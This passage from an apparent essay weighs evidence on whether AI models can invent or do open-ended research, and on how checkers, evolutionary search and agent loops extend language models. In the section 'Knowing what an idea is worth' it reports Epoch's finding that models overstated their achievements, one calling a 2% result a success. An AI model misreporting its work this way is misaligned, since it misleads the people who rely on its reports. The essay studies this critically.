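Outside mathematics, the record is much less impressive. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, directly tested whether models can invent. It asked them to devise an AI training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had never seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

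Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July by finding a counterexample. Whatever let it do that didn't carry over to a field where language models ought to do well.

The test sets a high bar because Epoch selected a successful method from all the ideas researchers had been trying. A randomly chosen engineer with the same budget might not have matched it either, so 15% is difficult to interpret without a human score. Two newer models did better but still fell short, and they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence about whether models can invent. Each repeat of the experiment will need a new discovery that isn't yet in the training data.

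In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose answers hadn't been published. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions judged the results and rejected both. Two cases are few, but they suggest that a model can write and run every experiment in a project without producing research a specialist would accept.

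METR's figures from August show the same unevenness on a larger scale. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply and mathematics seemed to be speeding up, but METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient. In one of these, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI had contributed five improvements, which together made up a fairly small part of the progress. In another contest, to train an image-recognition program, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before.

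Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. There is good reason to expect this gap, because reinforcement learning needs a way to determine which outputs to reward. The proof assistant Lean can check a finished proof automatically, but no similar tool can determine whether a research project was worth doing.

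That explains the agents' failure in the study by Kirgis and colleagues better than it explains the rest. Anyone can measure how much a training method improves a model, and the speed contests are even easier to score. Perhaps it matters how long each check takes and how clear the result is, because a training experiment can take hours and give a noisy result. METR suggests some less interesting explanations. People may have spent far more on looking for vulnerabilities, and the labs may be keeping their best algorithms secret. METR also says it is puzzled that cheap AI methods for optimisation, which beat existing records in January, haven't had more effect.

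Even if models made no further progress in mathematics, these tests would count against treating the Riemann proof as a sign of general intelligence. Chollet's standard for intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, and a mathematician as good as Fable 5 could presumably learn to improve a training method faster than Fable 5 did.

### Knowing what an idea is worth

Epoch also found that the models' reports overstated what they had achieved. A model that reaches 2% of a target and calls its work a success either can't tell a good result from a poor one or has learned that people like confident reports. In either case, it would be an unreliable judge of its own ideas.

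The vulnerability figures may support the same conclusion. By late June 2026, METR had counted 36 new vulnerabilities in cURL that year. Of the 15 with a credit to AI, 12 were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. But the numbers are small, and people may have found more of the serious flaws in earlier years.

Models deserve more credit than this for their work in mathematics. Nobody proves a hard theorem by trying every possible step, and three hours of computing leaves little room for waste. At each stage the model has to drop most of its ideas and keep the one that might lead to a proof, which is the skill that critics said people have and models lack. Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts before anything had confirmed that it was the right length.

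But the goal was fixed throughout, and Lean would show whether the idea had worked. People have done nearly all the work of deciding whether a theorem is interesting. Litt called the unit distance result exciting, and Sauer noticed that two of the October solutions were creative. Mathematicians still read through a model's output and pick out the part that deserves a second paper, and no one has shown that a model can do this well.

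## Language models as parts of larger systems

A separate program can sometimes evaluate a language model's ideas, so engineers don't have to wait for models that can evaluate their own. In systems built this way, the language model is a component that produces candidate ideas, and other parts check, store and compare them. Researchers can remove or replace one part at a time and measure how much worse the system gets.

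### Drafting a plan and checking it

Subbarao Kambhampati, who helped to create PlanBench, thinks that language models can't plan but are good at suggesting plans. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues proposed pairing a model with programs that check its suggestions. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the design on scheduling tasks. To plan a holiday, their system goes through these steps:

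1. A program writes a prompt containing the request, an example, and data on flights, hotels and restaurants.
2. The model writes a plan in a fixed format.
3. One checker confirms that the other programs can read the plan.
4. Further checkers compare it with the rules, such as the budget.
5. If a checker finds a mistake, a control program returns the plan to the model with a list of errors, and the model tries again.
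6. The system outputs the plan once it passes every check, or gives up after ten rounds.

In one case, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, planned a three-day trip to Myrtle Beach and chose a room with a minimum stay longer than the trip. A checker reported this error and a breakfast that didn't match the data.

| Task | GPT-4o mini alone | With checkers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | With checkers |
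|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays with hotels and meals | 3% | 15% | 4% | 25% |
| Trips through several cities | 6% | 12% | 39% | 47% |
| Meeting friends around a city | 33% | 52% | 57% | 70% |
| Finding a free time in calendars | 37% | 62% | 73% | 89% |

The system never outputs a plan that breaks a rule it checks, but it often outputs nothing. Even with Claude, it found no valid plan for three-quarters of the holidays. On the other three tasks, replacing GPT-4o mini with Claude helped more than adding checkers did.

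Small changes to the loop also affected performance. GPT-4o mini did worse when the control program reported only that a meeting time didn't work than when it also gave the reasons. Asking the model for several answers at each step raised its calendar score from 62% to 87%. On the holiday task, the larger GPT-4o rose from 21% to 36% when the program provided a very simple kind of memory by deleting hotels that had already failed a check.

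Gundawar and colleagues checked travel plans with the tests' own marking code, but most travellers don't have a program that can do this. The researchers also found that GPT-4 Turbo could write checkers that worked about as well after small corrections, so the model could help build the part meant to make up for its weaknesses.

These were 2024 models without special training in reasoning. Without a checker, Gemini 3.1 Pro has since solved more planning tasks than a dedicated planning program, so it is no longer accurate to say that the best models can't plan. An outside checker is still useful because it can guarantee that a plan follows the rules.

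### FunSearch and a game of cards

In the card game Set, each card has four features, each with three possible values, which makes 81 cards. Three cards form a set if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. Mathematicians call a collection that contains no set a cap set, and the largest one in the game has 20 cards. They also study versions with more features. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and the largest known cap set had 496 until a system called FunSearch found one with 512.

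Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe how FunSearch works. The language model doesn't pick the cards. It writes a short function that gives each card a priority:

1. A person writes a program that adds cards in order of priority and skips any that would complete a set. Only the priority function is left to improve.
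2. FunSearch puts two earlier versions of the function in a prompt, and the model writes a new one.
3. An evaluator runs the program and counts the cards in the resulting collection.
4. FunSearch stores the versions that work and uses the better ones in later prompts. It keeps several separate populations of programs and regularly replaces the worst populations with copies from the best.

Only 4 of 140 runs found the 512-card collection. To see which parts of the system mattered, the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* used a related problem whose full solution has 3,003 members.

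| Change to FunSearch | Runs that found the full solution |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier function in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| A single population | 0 of 5 |
| The same starting prompt every time | 0 of 5 |
| No program written by a person around the function | 0 of 5 |
| A weaker language model | 0 of 5 |
| Random changes to the code instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

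Five runs are too few to distinguish confidently between two successes and none. The sizes of the solutions are more informative, and they show that FunSearch needed a language model, but not necessarily the best one. The weaker model still found solutions large enough to improve on the best previous result for the underlying problem. Random changes never got within 240 members of the full solution, even after more than 50 million programs, although the researchers had designed these changes with the best known programs in mind.

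Random changes still did better than expected, which the researchers attributed to the rest of the system. A person had already reduced the problem to writing one short function, and the evaluator could score each attempt exactly.

### How much the search adds

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor at Google DeepMind, uses the same loop with stronger models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues report in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the system can change hundreds of lines of code, where FunSearch changed 10 to 20, and that it needs thousands of attempts instead of millions. AlphaEvolve also does better as its models improve, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger models.

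AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Novikov and colleagues got worse results when they used only a small model, removed background information from the prompts, or started from the same program at every attempt.

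*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) examined whether the search needs to be so elaborate by comparing ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. The first asks the model for many separate programs and keeps the best. The second puts a random selection of earlier working programs in the prompt, regardless of their scores. With $20 to spend on each of nine mathematical problems, the first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and the second on six.

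The simple methods sometimes did worse than AlphaEvolve, which probably had a larger budget. On the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593, both simple methods 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that the simple methods also did worse than more elaborate ones in the three areas it examined, but the alternative it proposes is simple too. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), a basic evolutionary search needed more than twice as many attempts as the full system to match its result on a circle-packing problem. By contrast, *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) found similar results on one type of problem whether 200 rounds went to a single search or were split among two, five or ten. A good search can save many attempts, but no single design is clearly essential.

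How people set up the problem often matters more than the search itself. In one problem, the aim was to make a certain number as small as possible. AlphaEvolve and the other methods lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. Restating the problem improved the result about 20 times as much as the original search had. Hints also matter. ShinkaEvolve found the best circle packing in all three runs when the prompt contained expert advice, but in only one of three without it.

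A system built around a language model can also draw on published research. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) found that a system relying on the language model's own knowledge raised its score on a molecular prediction task from 0.791 to 0.797. When the system could look up research, it reached 0.815.

According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically supplies AlphaEvolve's evaluator. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer also supplies the instructions and a first program. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

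### A model in the place of intuition

*Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* (Sun, 2024) proposes a system that, unlike FunSearch, is meant to imitate a mind. The cognitive scientist Ron Sun has long worked on Clarion, a computer model of the human mind with separate subsystems for action, reasoning and memory, motives, and regulating the other subsystems. Each subsystem has an implicit lower level, which uses neural networks, and an explicit upper level, which uses symbols and rules.

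In the new version, Clarion_L, language models supply the lower level. One handles intuition in the reasoning subsystem and another handles instinct in the action subsystem. The symbols and rules stay in the upper level. LeCun would use the language model mainly to put finished thoughts into words, and Buckner compares it to inner speech, but Sun places it below the level of conscious thought.

Knowledge also passes between the two levels. Suppose the lower level has learned from many journeys that a late first train usually means a missed connection. Clarion_L could turn this pattern into an explicit rule, a process Sun calls bottom-up learning. In top-down learning, a rule becomes part of the system's intuition through frequent use. Activating a concept at one level also activates the matching concept at the other.

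Sun cited experiments in which language models made mistakes like people's as evidence that the models capture intuition. For example, both models and people reason more accurately when the logically correct answer is also believable. In a test of predicting someone's false belief, a model was right 74.5% of the time and people 82.7%. Sun concluded that models lacked rigorous reasoning, which the upper level would add.

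That conclusion has held up poorly, since models now write long proofs that Lean accepts. Experiments on Claude's J-space also suggest that one network can use information in both automatic and more deliberate ways. Sun allowed that larger models might eventually master symbols, but he would still keep a separate explicit level because people could inspect and control it more easily. This is a good reason to build Clarion_L, but it doesn't show that general intelligence needs separate levels. The article also contains no experiment comparing Clarion_L with a language model on its own.

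### What agents can do

Most current agents have a much simpler design. A program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. The model writes a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. If the input gets too long, the program can replace part of it with a summary or let the model save notes in files. The agent may also start more copies of the model to share the work.

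METR measures such agents by their time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that they complete half the time. A simple curve for estimating it is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 27 hours and an invented β of 1, an agent would complete 90% of three-hour tasks, but it would reach 80% reliability only on tasks shorter than seven hours.

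Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure on METR's tasks was about an hour, and it is now doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The exact horizon is uncertain because METR has to estimate how long the tasks would take people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a plausible systematic error in those estimates could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all his analyses.

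Agents do less well when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't find any of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that agents score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it.

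Horizons also look shorter in ordinary work. OpenAI reported in November that when its staff gave agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% reliability, horizons estimated from METR's measure are 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's own data. The two figures needn't conflict, because OpenAI's staff may give agents vaguer tasks than METR does, or save the hardest ones for them.

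The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent's work on real freelance projects is judged at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Progress has been very fast, but even the best agent still falls short on most projects. The index scores whole agents, so it doesn't separate gains due to better models from gains due to better tools.

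### Goals, memory and learning

As in the mathematical work, a person usually still sets an agent's goal. In these systems, no part added to the language model decides which problems are worth solving. In a freelance project, the client has already decided what is worth paying for. Outside mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made new discoveries, and advised on how to state them.

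Lasting memory is easier to add, because an agent can keep files as an office worker keeps a notebook. But a notebook helps only if the worker writes down the right things and looks them up at the right time. It also can't hold everything she learns from practice, such as a feel for which invoices look wrong.

Continual learning would mean changing the model itself. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* describes two systems that do this. EvoTune (2025) uses reinforcement learning to update the model with solutions from an evolutionary search. TTT-Discover (2026) adapts the model while it works on a problem. In the paper's comparisons, asking a model for more programs worked better than changing its parameters, whether by learning or at random. Those comparisons measured success on the problem at hand, not whether the model kept what it learned without losing older skills.

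Some of AlphaEvolve's discoveries have already helped Google train language models. One sped up part of the calculation and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. But engineers had to put the improvement into use, and faster training doesn't mean that a model retains what it discovered.

### Dividing the credit

One interpretation of these results is that the added parts show what the model lacks. FunSearch failed without an evolving set of programs, and GPT-4o planned better when a program removed hotels the model had already tried. Another interpretation is that most of the intelligence must come from the model, because the added parts are so simple. The second of Gideoni and colleagues' methods has only three settings of its own and fits in a single file of code, yet it often matches a system with dozens of settings.

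A part can be both simple and essential. A car won't start without its key, but the key is a small part of the car's engineering. The claim that a language model would be enough for general intelligence once other parts are added is stronger if those parts are simple, like the key. A program that checks whether circles overlap adds very little intelligence, but an expert who spends months working out what to reward adds a lot, as does one who finds a better way to state the problem. We can easily miss these human contributions if we compare the model only with the software around it.

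The best way to separate the two readings would be to test several models in several systems, with the same tasks and budget. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

| | Plain loop | Added planner, checker and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 40% |
| Newer model | 50% | 55% |

Here the added parts raise the older model's score by 30 points but the newer one's by only 5, so the newer model can apparently do most of what the parts do without them. If the parts instead raised the newer model's score from 50% to 90%, they would still be providing something it lacked.

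The scheduling results already form a small grid of this kind, and they are mixed. On calendar tasks, checkers added 25 points to GPT-4o mini's score and 16 to the score of Claude, the stronger model. On holiday tasks, they added 12 and 21 points, respectively. Claude had less room to improve on calendar tasks, which may partly explain its smaller gain there, but it clearly still needed the checkers on holiday tasks. Repeating this comparison with 2026 models would be useful.

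*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a related experiment with human participants. METR gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the task stayed the same, the difference can be attributed to the model, though the pilot was small and the result is uncertain. METR could measure what tools contribute by varying them in the same way.

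A fair test would require engineers to finish each system before seeing the tasks, and researchers to count the hours people spent on instructions, hints and evaluators. Otherwise a system could score well because someone had solved part of the problem in advance. By Chollet's definition, that help is built-in knowledge and should count against the system's intelligence.

Testing how well an agent learns would take longer. Researchers could give two copies of an agent 50 related jobs at one company, erasing one copy's notes after each job, and compare how quickly both copies and a new employee improve. If the copy with notes improved as fast as the employee, saved notes would be enough to fill the gap in learning. If it kept making beginner's mistakes despite having notes on how to avoid them, the model itself would lack the necessary ability, and more notes wouldn't help.
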